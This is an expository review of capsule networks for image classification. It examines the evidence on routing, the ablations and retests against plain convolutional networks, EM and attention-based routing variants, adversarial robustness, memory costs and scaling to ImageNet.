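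The affNIST test measures robustness to affine transformations, which shift, rotate, stretch or slant an image. The networks trained on digits placed at random on a larger black background, without artificial rotation or slanting, and then classified digits with small affine transformations. Sabour and colleagues stopped training CapsNet early, at 99.23% accuracy on untransformed digits, to match the baseline's 99.22%. This makes CapsNet's 13-point lead on transformed digits more convincing.

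The CIFAR-10 result is weaker. An ensemble of seven networks reached 89.4% accuracy, which Sabour and colleagues compared to the first results of convolutional networks on that dataset. They blamed the photographs' backgrounds, which vary too much for a network of reasonable size to model. Later researchers who trained single CapsNets on CIFAR-10 reported accuracies of around 75% to 77%, though their versions differed in details. CapsNet had an error rate of 2.7% on smallNORB, matching the best result at the time, and a reduced version had an error rate of 4.3% on SVHN.

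### What the paper's own ablation shows

CapsNet differed from its baselines in many ways at once, so the comparison alone cannot show which difference mattered. Sabour and colleagues also varied two of the ingredients, the routing and the reconstruction loss:

| Network | Reconstruction loss | MNIST error | Overlapping digits, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | no | 0.39% | 8.1% |
| CapsNet, one pass | no | 0.34% | not reported |
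| CapsNet, one pass | yes | 0.29% | 7.5% |
| CapsNet, three passes | no | 0.35% | not reported |
| CapsNet, three passes | yes | 0.25% | 5.2% |

With one pass, the couplings stay equal, so the network does no real routing. Without the reconstruction loss, three passes did no better on MNIST than one (0.35% error against 0.34%). That difference is a single image, and the results varied by about three images between training runs.

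With the reconstruction loss, two extra passes reduced the error from 0.29% to 0.25%, a difference of four images in 10,000. Sabour and colleagues concluded that the reconstruction loss improves routing by forcing the capsules to encode pose. But they also remarked that extra passes lead to overfitting, so the reconstruction loss may instead have helped by preventing it. The MNIST figures fit both explanations.

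The reconstruction loss made a larger difference, removing five errors with one routing pass and ten with three. The baseline was trained without this loss, although a decoder can also be attached to an ordinary network. The headline gap between 0.25% and 0.39% therefore reflects the reconstruction loss as well as the capsules.

The evidence for routing is stronger on overlapping digits, where the extra passes cut the error from 7.5% to 5.2%, most of the total gain over the baseline. But the reconstruction loss helped CapsNet more on this task than on MNIST. The decoder had to redraw each digit separately, so during training CapsNet received the two original images, while the baseline received only their labels.

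### Removing the routing

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations*, asked whether CapsNet needs routing at all. They began with a mathematical argument. In the total input to a digit capsule, each coupling coefficient multiplies a learned matrix, and the two could be merged into one:

sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ uᵢ = Σᵢ W′ᵢⱼ uᵢ

Training could then learn W′ directly, without the couplings. This argument is incomplete because routing computes new couplings for each image, while W′ is the same for all images. A learned matrix can absorb the average strength of a link but not its variation from image to image. Experiments are needed to determine whether that variation matters.

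Gu and Tresp compared four versions of CapsNet, training each five times from different random starting weights. The first used normal routing. The second also used normal routing but treated the couplings as constants when calculating gradients. In the third, the couplings were learned weights that did not depend on the image, and in the fourth, they were all equal. The table gives each version's average accuracy.

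| Couplings | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal routing | 99.41% | 92.12% | 91.32% | 74.64% |
| Normal routing, constant in the gradients | 99.29% | 91.53% | 90.75% | 74.26% |
| Learned, same for every image | 99.55% | 92.58% | 92.37% | 76.43% |
| All equal | 99.54% | 92.53% | 92.15% | 76.28% |

The networks that did not adapt their couplings to the image were slightly more accurate on all four datasets. The decoder also reconstructed digits with less error when the couplings were equal. Gu and Tresp found that votes for the correct digit came to agree during training with or without routing, so the matrices can learn to produce agreement by themselves.

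On affNIST, removing routing raised accuracy from 79% to 81.81%. Since the networks with and without routing had about the same accuracy on ordinary digits, routing cannot be the source of CapsNet's robustness. On overlapping digits, Gu and Tresp reported 95.49% accuracy without routing and 95% with it.

They then looked for what limited CapsNet's performance on affNIST. The primary capsules share weights across the grid, but the matrices that produce their votes do not. A matrix for the top left corner learns only from strokes that appear there during training, so its vote may be meaningless when a rotated digit puts an unfamiliar stroke in that corner. This is a problem for the theory of capsules, in which the matrices store the knowledge that does not change with viewpoint.

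To fix this, Gu and Tresp used the same matrix for all primary capsules' votes for a given digit and kept the couplings equal. Accuracy on affNIST rose to 93.21%, and the parameter count fell from 13.5 million to 7.5 million. When they put routing back into this version, accuracy dropped to 89.03%.

With one shared matrix and equal couplings, however, the total input to a digit capsule becomes

sⱼ = Σᵢ (1/10) Wⱼ uᵢ = (1/10) Wⱼ Σᵢ uᵢ

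The most robust of these capsule networks adds up all the primary capsules before applying the matrix. The sum doesn't depend on where on the grid each vector came from, so the network discards the arrangement of the parts across the whole image at once. Hinton had criticized pooling for discarding this kind of information.

Paik and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about routing from a wider comparison. They tested five routing methods against equal couplings and random couplings. On CIFAR-10, only one method scored higher than both, and its lead was smaller than the variation between runs. They also trained networks with routing and switched it off for the test. On smallNORB, the network trained with CapsNet's routing method scored 91.1% with routing on and 91.4% with it off.

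In a separate experiment on MNIST, they picked the winning digit in two ways, by the total of its votes before routing and by the total coupling strength it received afterwards. Both methods were right for 95.75% of images and both were wrong for 2.5%. Routing mostly strengthened the links to a digit that was already ahead. However, the convolutional network below their CapsNet layer had already averaged its features over the whole image, which left little spatial arrangement for routing to work with. The test is therefore more informative about accuracy than about parts and wholes.

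### Testing each component against plain networks

CapsNet without routing still has vector outputs, matrices and two special losses. *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) identifies five differences between CapsNet and an ordinary convolutional network and tests each of them. The table shows the accuracy with each component as it is in CapsNet and with it removed or replaced. The affNIST tests start from the improved network with a shared matrix and no routing, and the tests on overlapping digits start from the standard CapsNet.

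| Component | affNIST, with | affNIST, without | Overlapping digits, with | Overlapping digits, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 90.07% | 93.55% | 93.26% | 90.07% |
| Separate matrices for each primary capsule | 80.49% | 93.55% | 93.26% | 86.44% |
| Squashing function | 93.55% | 80.42% | 93.26% | 87.24% |
| Reconstruction loss | 93.55% | 93.49% | 93.26% | 90.17% |
| Margin loss (replaced by a standard loss) | 93.55% | 94.67% | 93.26% | 91.19% |

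Routing and separate matrices reduce accuracy on transformed digits and increase it on overlapping ones. A network can recognize a moved or slanted digit without using the positions of its strokes, but it needs those positions to separate two overlapping digits. Gu and colleagues attribute the gains on overlapping digits to the network's extra capacity to fit complicated patterns. Training and test accuracy rose and fell together, which fits that explanation.

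Routing does seem to help CapsNet separate overlapping digits, although Gu and Tresp found no benefit in an earlier experiment. The later experiment is stronger evidence because it repeated each measurement and changed only the routing. Its result also agrees with the 2017 ablation.

The reconstruction loss improved accuracy on this task by about three percentage points. In 2017, CapsNet beat its baseline by 2.9 points. Gu and colleagues trained on six million images rather than 60 million, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the baseline's lack of a decoder could account for much of that gap.

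For a fairer comparison on affNIST, Gu and colleagues kept CapsNet's two convolutional layers and replaced everything above them. Their network averages each feature over the whole image (global average pooling) and passes the averages to ten output neurons. It reached 94.11% accuracy with 5.3 million parameters, compared with 79% for CapsNet with 13.5 million. Global average pooling was already common in image classifiers, but the 2017 baseline didn't use it.

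They attribute CapsNet's lead over the original baseline to its larger detectors, which are 9 × 9 instead of 5 × 5. Their measurements support this only in part. With 5 × 5 detectors in both networks, CapsNet's lead shrinks from 13 points to four. But with 7 × 7 detectors, CapsNet reaches 75.8% and the baseline only about 67%, so larger detectors help CapsNet much more than the baseline. Something else in CapsNet must also contribute, although it raises accuracy less than global average pooling does.

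On overlapping digits, global average pooling hurts accuracy, and CapsNet clearly beats the network that won on affNIST. Gu and colleagues therefore returned to the original type of baseline, which has fully connected layers. They enlarged its detectors and removed some neurons to bring it close to CapsNet's size. This network reached 97.11%, compared with 95.18% for CapsNet, and it stayed ahead when they varied the amount of training data.

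Their remaining test concerned semantic representation, or how neatly the numbers in a capsule correspond to properties such as rotation and size. They transformed an image step by step, for example by rotating it, and measured how much each number in the correct digit's vector varied. The score is high if only one number varies and zero if all of them vary equally. For vertical shifts, CapsNet scored 0.046 and a plain network with a decoder scored 0.001. A third network, which had the decoder, the grouping into vectors and the squashing function but no routing, scored 0.319. It also scored higher than CapsNet on the other five transformations.

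Gu and colleagues count this third network as a convolutional network but also describe it as equivalent to CapsNet without routing, so its success is evidence against routing and in favour of the other capsule components. If only one of the 16 numbers varied, the score would be about 2.8 using natural logarithms. Even the network's best score is modest by comparison, so most properties remain spread over several numbers.

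Gu and colleagues point out that no single plain network beat CapsNet on all three tests. One network needed global average pooling and another had to avoid it. CapsNet handled all the tasks with almost the same design, which is an advantage if the aim is a general-purpose network. But the original paper presented its results as evidence for capsules and routing, and on each task a simpler design did better.

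### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. In 2018, Frosst, Sabour and Hinton claimed that capsule networks resist such attacks better than other networks. This was plausible because, if a network checks whether the parts of an object fit together, small changes to scattered pixels should not easily produce a consistent set of false parts.

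In *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019) tested the claim with four kinds of attack on four datasets. They chose capsule and convolutional networks whose accuracy on unaltered images differed by no more than about a quarter of a percentage point. Some attacks needed larger changes to fool the capsule network than the convolutional one, while others needed smaller changes. Michels and colleagues concluded that a sufficiently sophisticated attack fools both types about equally easily.

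In later tests, robustness varied with the network and dataset as well as the attack. *RobCaps* (Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues, 2023) compared DeepCaps, a deeper capsule network, with two convolutional networks: one of the same depth and similar structure but without capsules, and the widely used ResNet20. DeepCaps generally resisted attacks better than both on traffic signs and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, ResNet20 did better than DeepCaps against one of the two attacks and worse against the other. *MSPCaps* (2025) reports that the large version of its newer capsule network was very stable under attack, but the small version did worse than the original CapsNet once the attack was strong enough.

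The decoder can also help detect attacks. If an attack makes the network classify a 3 as an 8, the image the decoder redraws from the 8 capsule may look unlike the input. But researchers have since designed attacks specifically for capsule networks that evade this check more often. Gu and colleagues left adversarial images out of their own comparison because attacks and defences keep overtaking each other. The evidence doesn't support a general advantage for capsule networks, though they may have one in particular settings.

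### What survives, and the case for capsules

CapsNet does not outperform a matched baseline on affNIST or overlapping digits. On affNIST, the network that beat it had less than half as many parameters, so the claim that CapsNet needs fewer does not hold there. The MNIST record is harder to judge because none of these retests gave a plain network the same decoder and training as the CapsNet that reached 0.25% error. However, Gu and Tresp's own CapsNets with routing averaged 0.59% error, more than twice the original figure, and Michels and colleagues found that capsule and convolutional networks both had 0.6% error. Any advantage on MNIST is therefore small and depends on the details of training.

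The squashing function and the decoder do improve the representation of a digit's properties, and routing helps CapsNet with overlapping digits. The comparison by Marchisio and colleagues also gives some support to capsules themselves. DeepCaps and the convolutional network of similar structure were about equally accurate on ordinary images, but DeepCaps was much more accurate after affine transformations. However, only DeepCaps had a reconstruction loss, so capsules may not account for the whole difference.

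DeepCaps was more accurate than ResNet20 on transformed CIFAR-10 images (78.7% against 75.8%) but less accurate on affNIST (87.6% against 96.4%). Marchisio and colleagues credit the capsule structure, not the routing, for the robustness they found, because DeepCaps did slightly better on all three transformed datasets when they removed the routing.

Capsule researchers have mostly defended the approach on principle. In 2017, Sabour and colleagues compared capsule research to recurrent networks for speech recognition at the start of the century, when a promising idea still trailed a mature technology. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues repeated in 2022 that there are representational reasons to prefer capsules and that the research was still young. They also argued that common software and chips suit standard networks and make capsule networks unnecessarily slow. This slowness may have discouraged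 larger experiments, but it cannot explain the retest results, which came from small networks and many of the same datasets as the original paper.

The fullest defence comes from CapsNet's lead author, Sabour (2025), who argues in *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* that the problem capsules were meant to solve remains. She cites work from 2022 in which leading image classifiers failed when the viewpoint differed slightly from their training images. In her opinion, adding more viewpoints to the training data would treat the symptom rather than the cause. This is a fair objection to networks that need examples of every viewpoint, but it doesn't apply to the plain network that won on affNIST, which was trained without artificially rotated or slanted digits.

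Sabour also concedes that a single pass, without refining the couplings, is enough for top classification accuracy, but she maintains that further passes help the network generalize to unseen viewpoints. The affNIST results contradict this for small changes to flat images but leave open whether routing helps with larger rotations of solid objects.

Gu and Tresp did not claim that routing is useless, but they asked other researchers, "What is the routing procedure really good for?" One answer is that routing was supposed to produce the parse tree. A network with equal couplings can classify digits at least as well as CapsNet, but its couplings no longer indicate which parts belong to which whole.

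## Later capsule designs and how far they scaled

The year after CapsNet, Hinton and colleagues published a second capsule network, with a new kind of capsule and a new routing method. It did well on photographs of toys, and they planned to test much larger versions on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Other researchers eventually trained capsule networks on ImageNet, but only after replacing the iterative routing with methods that needed less computation, and the results were far worse than those of the best ordinary networks.

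### Matrix capsules and EM routing

A capsule in the 2018 design outputs a 4 × 4 pose matrix M and a separate activation a between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the capsule's entity is present. CapsNet had combined both in one vector.

Lower capsule i votes for the pose of higher capsule j by multiplying its pose by a learned matrix:

Vᵢⱼ = Mᵢ Wᵢⱼ

Wᵢⱼ is also 4 × 4, so it has 16 weights, while a CapsNet matrix that maps one 16-number vector to another has 256.

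Routing treats each vote as a point in 16-dimensional space and fits a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution, to the votes for each higher capsule. The centre of the Gaussian becomes the capsule's pose, and its width shows how well the votes agree. Routing fits the Gaussians with expectation-maximization (EM), a statistical method for finding clusters. EM starts with equal assignments Rᵢⱼ of each lower capsule to all the higher ones, then alternates between two steps.

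The M-step keeps the assignments fixed and refits the Gaussians. Each vote has the weight rᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ aᵢ, so capsules whose entity is absent count for little. For each of the 16 numbers h in a vote, the centre and the variance are

μⱼʰ = Σᵢ rᵢⱼ Vᵢⱼʰ / Σᵢ rᵢⱼ

(σⱼʰ)² = Σᵢ rᵢⱼ (Vᵢⱼʰ − μⱼʰ)² / Σᵢ rᵢⱼ

The same step sets the activation of the higher capsule:

aⱼ = logistic( λ ( βₐ − Σₕ (βᵤ + log σⱼʰ) Σᵢ rᵢⱼ ) )

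The logistic function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Hinton and colleagues derive the rule from the amount of information needed to describe the lower capsules' poses. If capsule j stays off, each pose assigned to it takes a fixed amount of information to describe. If it switches on, the Gaussian takes a fixed amount, and each vote adds an amount that depends on its distance from the centre. Switching on gives a shorter description when the votes form a tight cluster. Training sets βₐ and βᵤ, while the designer makes λ grow from pass to pass so that the decision becomes sharper.

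The E-step keeps the Gaussians fixed and reassigns the lower capsules. If pᵢⱼ is the probability density of capsule i's vote under the Gaussian of capsule j, the new assignment is

Rᵢⱼ = aⱼ pᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖ pᵢₖ

Suppose three fully active capsules cast single-number votes of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 for A, and 0, 2 and 4 for B. With βₐ and βᵤ at 0 and λ at 1, the M-step gives A a width of 0.08 and an activation of 0.98, and gives B a width of 1.63 and an activation of 0.32. The E-step then raises the three assignments to A from 0.50 to 0.99, 0.97 and 0.98. The second capsule's vote for B falls on B's centre, but 97% of the capsule is assigned to A because a narrow Gaussian has a much higher density than a wide one.

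### The smallNORB results

The network has one ordinary convolutional layer, a layer of primary capsules, two convolutional capsule layers and a final layer with one capsule per class. Each capsule in the convolutional capsule layers receives votes only from a 3 × 3 neighbourhood in the layer below. Hinton and colleagues developed the design on smallNORB, a dataset of images of toy animals, people, aeroplanes, cars and trucks, taken from 18 directions and nine heights under six kinds of lighting. The toys are all painted the same green, and the test set contains different toys from the training set, so a network has to recognize them by shape.

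The capsule network had an error rate of 1.8%, or 1.4% when it averaged its answers over several crops of each image. The best earlier result was 2.56%. A convolutional baseline, which Hinton and colleagues had tuned extensively, reached 5.2% with 4.2 million parameters, compared with 310,000 for the capsule network. They also varied the parts of their design:

| Version | Error on smallNORB |
|---|---|
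| Full design, three passes | 1.8% |
| One pass | 9.7% |
| Two passes | 2.2% |
| Five passes | 3.9% |
| Vectors in place of pose matrices | 2.9% |
| No position added to the votes for the class capsules | 2.6% |
| CapsNet's margin loss | 3.2% |
| Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers | 5.8% |

Routing matters far more here than in CapsNet's digit tests. With one routing pass, the assignments stay equal and the error is five times as high as with three. The loss function also matters. The full design uses a "spread loss", which penalizes any wrong class whose activation comes within a set margin of the right one's. When trained with cross-entropy, the capsule network did slightly worse than the convolutional baseline, so its lead depends on a loss that Hinton and colleagues do not report trying on the baseline.

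They also tested viewpoints that were missing from training. Both networks were trained on toys seen from six of the 18 directions, and the capsule network's training was stopped when its error on those directions matched the baseline's 3.7%. On the other directions, the capsule network's error was 13.5% and the baseline's was 20%. In a similar test with unseen heights, the errors were 12.3% and 17.8%. This was the best evidence so far for the claim that capsules generalize across viewpoints, although the baseline, with two max-pooling layers, was simple for 2018.

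### Keeping the Gaussians from collapsing

Other researchers found EM routing hard to reproduce. *Avoiding Implementation Pitfalls of "Matrix Capsules with EM Routing"* (2019) notes that Hinton and colleagues had not released their code, and suggests that this slowed later work. One of the three pitfalls it describes occurs when a higher capsule receives votes from only one lower capsule. A single vote has no spread, so the width of the Gaussian shrinks to zero and the density becomes infinite.

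The problem can also arise when there are several votes. If a Gaussian's centre lies close to one vote, the E-step assigns more of that vote to it, the M-step narrows the Gaussian around the vote, and the two steps continue to reinforce each other. Paik and colleagues argue that capsule networks are especially prone to this because they have so few points to fit. A layer with 3 × 3 neighbourhoods has only about nine votes for each Gaussian.

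De Sousa Ribeiro, Leontidis and Kollias (2019), in *Capsule Routing via Variational Bayes*, prevent the collapse by giving each Gaussian a prior, an assumption about its centre and width that holds before any votes arrive. In their method, the centre is

(r · v̄ + κ₀ · m₀) / (r + κ₀)

where r is the total weight of the votes, v̄ is their average, m₀ is the centre assumed in advance and κ₀ is the strength of that assumption. They set m₀ to 0 and κ₀ to 1. A single vote of 4 with full weight therefore gives a centre of 2 and not 4, and the prior also stops the width from falling to zero. More votes reduce the influence of the prior.

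This version had an error rate of 1.6% on smallNORB with 169,000 parameters. When De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues used their own implementation of EM routing in the same network, the error rate was 1.97%. Their method was also almost 20% faster than EM routing, mainly because it calculates the activations only once, after the last pass.

The capsule network reached 96.9% on affNIST, which has rotated and slanted digits, when its accuracy on ordinary digits was matched to that of earlier capsule networks. The plain network that Gu and colleagues later compared with CapsNet reached 94.11%, though the two papers trained their networks differently. The affNIST test did not include a version of the capsule network without routing. On CIFAR-10, its error fell from 11.2% to 7.8% when eight ordinary convolutional layers replaced the few at the bottom of the network.

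### Routing in a single pass

Several groups dropped the repeated passes altogether. The simplest replacement is the one that Hahn, Pyeon and Kim (2019), in *Self-Routing Capsule Networks*, borrowed from mixtures of experts. Each lower capsule has a second learned matrix Gᵢ, which calculates the coupling coefficients directly from the capsule's own pose:

cᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(Gᵢ uᵢ)

In self-routing, a higher capsule's activation is the average of the couplings it receives, weighted by the activations of the lower capsules. The couplings still vary from image to image, but they no longer depend on other capsules' votes. Self-routing therefore drops the test for agreement between predictions that motivated capsules. For example, if a mouth is where the left eye should be, the mouth and nose capsules can still both activate the face capsule.

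Hahn and colleagues placed different kinds of capsule layers on top of the same convolutional network, ResNet-20, and counted the arithmetic operations needed for one image:

| Top of the network | Operations (millions) | CIFAR-10 error | SVHN error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, no capsules | 41 | 7.94% | 3.55% |
| CapsNet's routing, two stages | 232 | 7.86% | 3.17% |
| EM routing, two stages | 174 | 12.52% | 3.70% |
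| Self-routing, two stages | 140 | 7.86% | 3.12% |

Self-routing was as accurate as CapsNet's routing and required less computation. However, the network without capsules was almost as accurate on CIFAR-10 with less than a third of the operations. Hahn and colleagues suggest that dividing the work among capsules helps little because these datasets require little specialization. They attribute EM routing's poor result to its 4 × 4 matrices, which may be too restrictive for complicated images.

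Ahmed and Torresani (2019), in *STAR-CAPS*, also tried to reduce the resources needed for voting. Each lower capsule multiplies its pose by one matrix instead of a different matrix for every parent. A small convolutional network then calculates how much each number in the result should contribute to each parent, and a second one switches the whole connection on or off. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, this network reached 67.66% accuracy, while their EM network failed to train properly and reached 19%. Using one matrix makes the network harder to interpret, because in capsule theory each matrix stores how one kind of part relates to one kind of whole, and a single matrix per part cannot do this for several wholes.

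In 2021, Mazzia, Salvetti and Chiaberge published Efficient-CapsNet, a capsule network with only about 160,000 parameters. It also replaces the routing passes with an attention calculation, and it uses a gentler squashing function that turns a length z into 1 − exp(−z). This function shortens a vector of length 0.1 to 0.095, whereas CapsNet's function would shorten it to 0.01. Mitterreiter and colleagues adopted it for their experiments because networks with many capsule layers need the gentler function.

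Zhao and Cheng (2021), in *Capsule networks with non-iterative cluster routing*, brought agreement back in a different form. In their network, each type of lower capsule casts several votes for the same parent, using several matrices, and sends the average of these votes. If the votes have a standard deviation σᵢ, the weight of that average is

cᵢ = (1/σᵢ) / Σₖ (1/σₖ)

They calculate this separately for each number in the vote. For example, two clusters with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.4 get weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The votes come from one type of capsule in a small neighbourhood, so their agreement measures how consistent one kind of part is, not whether a mouth and a nose predict the same face.

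Their best network had an error rate of 7.37% on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.90% for a plain convolutional network with somewhat more parameters. On SVHN, the plain network was slightly better, with 3.30% against 3.37%.

### Routing compared with attention

Ahmed and Torresani, and Zhao and Cheng after them, drew on the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Its central operation, self-attention, closely resembles routing. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each as a vector. From each token it calculates a query, a key and a value. To update token j, it compares j's query with the key of every token i, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values.

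The closest capsule counterpart comes from Tsai, Srivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Capsules with Inverted Dot-Product Attention Routing*. If pⱼ is the current pose of parent j and vᵢⱼ is capsule i's vote for it, each pass computes

rᵢⱼ = exp(pⱼ · vᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(pₖ · vᵢₖ)

pⱼ ← LayerNorm( Σᵢ rᵢⱼ vᵢⱼ )

The parent's pose acts as the query, and the votes act as both keys and values. The important difference from self-attention is that the sum in the denominator runs over parents rather than inputs.

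Suppose two parts each score 2 with whole A and 0 with whole B. With the capsule softmax, each part sends 88% of its output to A and 12% to B. With the transformer's softmax, A and B each take half their input from each part, so B receives as much input as A even though neither part fits it well. Self-attention thus lets one input contribute to any number of outputs and ensures that every output receives input. Routing gives each part roughly one parent, as a parse tree requires, but some parents may receive very little.

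A transformer uses the same query, key and value matrices for all tokens, so longer sequences don't need more matrices, whereas CapsNet has a separate matrix for every pair of capsules. Self-attention also runs once per layer, while capsule routing usually runs more than once.

Tsai and colleagues made two other changes so that deeper capsule networks could be trained. First, they replaced the squashing function with layer normalization, which rescales a set of numbers to a common mean and spread. This gives all parents' poses about the same length, so the leading parent loses the advantage it gets from a longer output in CapsNet. Second, they ran every pass after the first in all layers at once. In earlier networks, each layer finishes all its passes before the next begins, and the resulting long chain of operations can weaken the training signal. With these changes, accuracy rose with the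 number of passes, whereas with CapsNet's routing it fell slightly.

They then compared routing methods on top of a single convolutional layer and on top of a stack of convolutional residual blocks, which add their input to their output and are easier to train at depth. The figures are the best test accuracies with one to five passes.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Parameters (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
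| CapsNet's routing, single layer | 84.08% | 56.96% | 8.0 million |
| EM routing, single layer | 82.19% | 37.73% | 0.5 million |
| Tsai and colleagues, single layer | 85.17% | 57.32% | 0.6 million |
| Plain network, three convolutional layers | 87.10% | 62.30% | 18.9 million |
| CapsNet's routing, residual blocks | 92.65% | 71.70% | 12.5 million |
| EM routing, residual blocks | 92.15% | 58.08% | 1.7 million |
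| Tsai and colleagues, residual blocks | 95.14% | 78.02% | 1.8 million |
| ResNet-18, no capsules | 95.11% | 77.92% | 11.2 million |

The new routing beat the older methods in both settings, and with residual blocks it matched ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with about a sixth of the parameters. Changing the convolutional layers had a much larger effect there than changing the routing, however. On CIFAR-100, replacing EM routing with the new method added about 20 points of accuracy, roughly as much as changing the convolutional layers did. No capsule network built on only one convolutional layer matched the plain convolutional network.

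Capsules again did better on overlapping digits. On a dataset that mixes single and overlapping digits, a version with vector capsules reached 85.74% accuracy, compared with 79.81% for a plain network, but it had more than twice as many parameters. A version with matrix capsules reached 80.59% with half as many parameters as the plain network.

### What unseen viewpoints reveal about agreement

Several later papers repeated the smallNORB test with unseen viewpoints, making it possible to examine whether the advantage comes from agreement between parts. All the networks in the table had about the same accuracy on familiar viewpoints.

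| Network | Unseen directions | Unseen heights |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional baseline | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| EM routing | 86.5% | 87.7% |
| Variational Bayes routing | 88.7% | 88.4% |
| STAR-Caps | 86.3% | not reported |
| Cluster routing | 86.9% | 86.6% |

STAR-Caps does not compare votes, and cluster routing compares only votes from capsules of the same type, yet both did about as well as EM routing. In a separate comparison on a different base network, self-routing scored 80.1% on unseen directions, compared with 79.8% for EM routing and 79.7% for CapsNet's routing. Most of the advantage over the baseline therefore does not require parts to agree on a whole.

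The variational Bayes version does rely on agreement, and it has the highest scores. It beat EM routing in the same network by 0.5 to 1.3 points, so a better way of measuring agreement may help a little. The comparison doesn't include a capsule network with equal couplings, so we can't tell from it how much routing contributes in total.

### Whether routing and depth improve accuracy

Paik and colleagues included equal couplings as a control in their comparison of five routing methods, though not for unseen viewpoints. Their capsules sat on top of ResNet-34, a deep convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, EM routing reached 92.6% accuracy after three passes and 93.0% with equal couplings. One attention-based method fell from 93.2% with equal couplings to 70.3% after three passes.

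Routing didn't improve robustness either. Networks trained on digits rotated by at most 30 degrees were tested on digits at any angle. With EM routing, accuracy was 52.3% after three passes and 60.4% with equal couplings. With CapsNet's routing, it was 59.1% and 61.7%. When the digits moved to unfamiliar positions, CapsNet's routing scored 96.4% after three passes and 99.0% with equal couplings. On the standard smallNORB test, EM routing was ahead by 0.4 points, which is within the variation between runs.

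Similarly, when they adjusted the strength of EM routing, accuracy tended to improve as the routing behaved more like equal couplings.

Two results suggest that routing does help. In Hinton and colleagues' network, using three routing passes instead of one cut the smallNORB error from 9.7% to 1.8%. In Zhao and Cheng's network, fixing the couplings at equal values raised the CIFAR-10 error from 7.89% to 32.96%, and they concluded that couplings must depend on the image.

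Zhao and Cheng's result is less informative than it looks, because the large drop could come from losing nonlinearity rather than from losing the assignment of parts to wholes. A neural network needs nonlinear operations, since a stack of purely linear layers can do no more than a single one. Zhao and Cheng's capsule layers get most of their nonlinearity from the routing. With equal couplings, each layer only multiplies and averages, leaving layer normalization as the only nonlinear step. Hinton and colleagues' network may have the same problem to a lesser degree, since its activations remain nonlinear after one pass.

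The number of layers before routing may also explain part of the conflict. Paik and colleagues had 34 layers doing most of the recognition before routing began, while Hinton and colleagues had one. However, Paik and colleagues also tried a two-layer feature extractor and saw no improvement. The evidence suggests that some capsule networks depend on their routing, but networks with good convolutional features do as well or better without it.

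Adding capsule layers should let a network form taller parse trees, in which parts have parts of their own. Paik and colleagues tried two to five capsule layers and reported that the extra layers did not help, but gave no figures. *Vanishing Activations* (2023) tested one to ten convolutional capsule layers with EM routing, variational Bayes routing and self-routing on five datasets. Deeper networks had more dead capsules, whose output stayed near zero for every input, and accuracy was lower where more capsules were dead.

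In another experiment, Paik and colleagues regrouped the capsules' neurons in an arbitrary but fixed way. If routing had taught the neurons in each capsule to describe one entity together, this should have harmed training, but they saw no harm. They mention this result only briefly, also without figures, so it is weak evidence.

### Time and memory

Ahmed and Torresani analysed how much computation a capsule layer needs. If a layer has n types of capsule below, m types above and a neighbourhood of k × k, voting takes k² × n × m matrix multiplications at each position. In Hinton and colleagues' network, where k is 3 and n and m are both 32, this comes to 9,216. Each routing pass adds more multiplications and exponentials, and EM routing needs two steps per pass.

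Memory is a bigger obstacle. An ordinary neuron can discard its weighted inputs after adding them up, but routing has to compare the votes one by one, so the network must keep all of them until the last pass. At each position, the 9,216 votes contain 16 numbers each, or about 147,000 in total, while the layer's output has only 544. Training also needs the intermediate results from every pass. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, a usual size for ImageNet, has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR image. *ProtoCaps* (2023), which introduced another routing method without repeated passes, attributes capsule networks' difficulty with such images to their computing requirements.

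Some of this extra time and memory use comes from the software. Tsai and colleagues later pointed to a second implementation of their network that was equally accurate and needed only slightly more time and memory than a plain convolutional network. But in *Masked Capsule Autoencoders*, Everett, Zhong and Leontidis (2024) could not train three older methods (CapsNet, EM routing and variational Bayes routing) on ImageNet-sized photographs because the methods needed too much memory, even though the datasets had only ten classes.

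### From ten classes to a thousand

In 2019, STAR-Caps became the first of these designs with reported results on the full ImageNet dataset, which has 1,000 classes. Its first choice of class was correct for 60.07% of the images, and the correct class was among its first five choices for 85.66%. Zhao and Cheng reached 63.87% and 88.98% on the same measures in 2021, but in 2023 Mitterreiter and colleagues cited the STAR-Caps result as the best for capsules.

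Mitterreiter and colleagues compare the 60.07% with 90.88% for the best transformer and 90.02% for the best convolutional network. Those were very large models trained on many additional images, so the gap overstates the disadvantage of capsules themselves. Neither capsule paper reports an ImageNet result for a plain network of similar size, which would have been a fairer comparison.

Both ImageNet networks begin with an ordinary convolutional layer and a residual block, which do some of the recognition before the capsule layers. Both also divide each parent capsule's input among the lower capsules, as a transformer does, whereas CapsNet divides each lower capsule's output among the parents. These two networks, which scaled furthest among capsule networks, therefore lack the competition between wholes that was supposed to make capsules interpretable. A part can contribute fully to several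 wholes, so the couplings do not define a parse tree in the original sense.

Everett and colleagues tried to improve the training rather than the routing. They hid half the patches of each photograph and trained the network to reconstruct them without labels, then trained it to classify. They tested it on two ten-class subsets of ImageNet: Imagenette, whose classes are easy to tell apart, and Imagewoof, whose classes are all dog breeds.

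| Network | Imagenette | Imagewoof |
|---|---|---|
| Self-routing | 45.2% | 32.5% |
| ProtoCaps | 74.4% | 59.0% |
| Everett and colleagues, without the first stage | 73.1% | 55.9% |
| Everett and colleagues, with the first stage | 82.1% | 61.8% |

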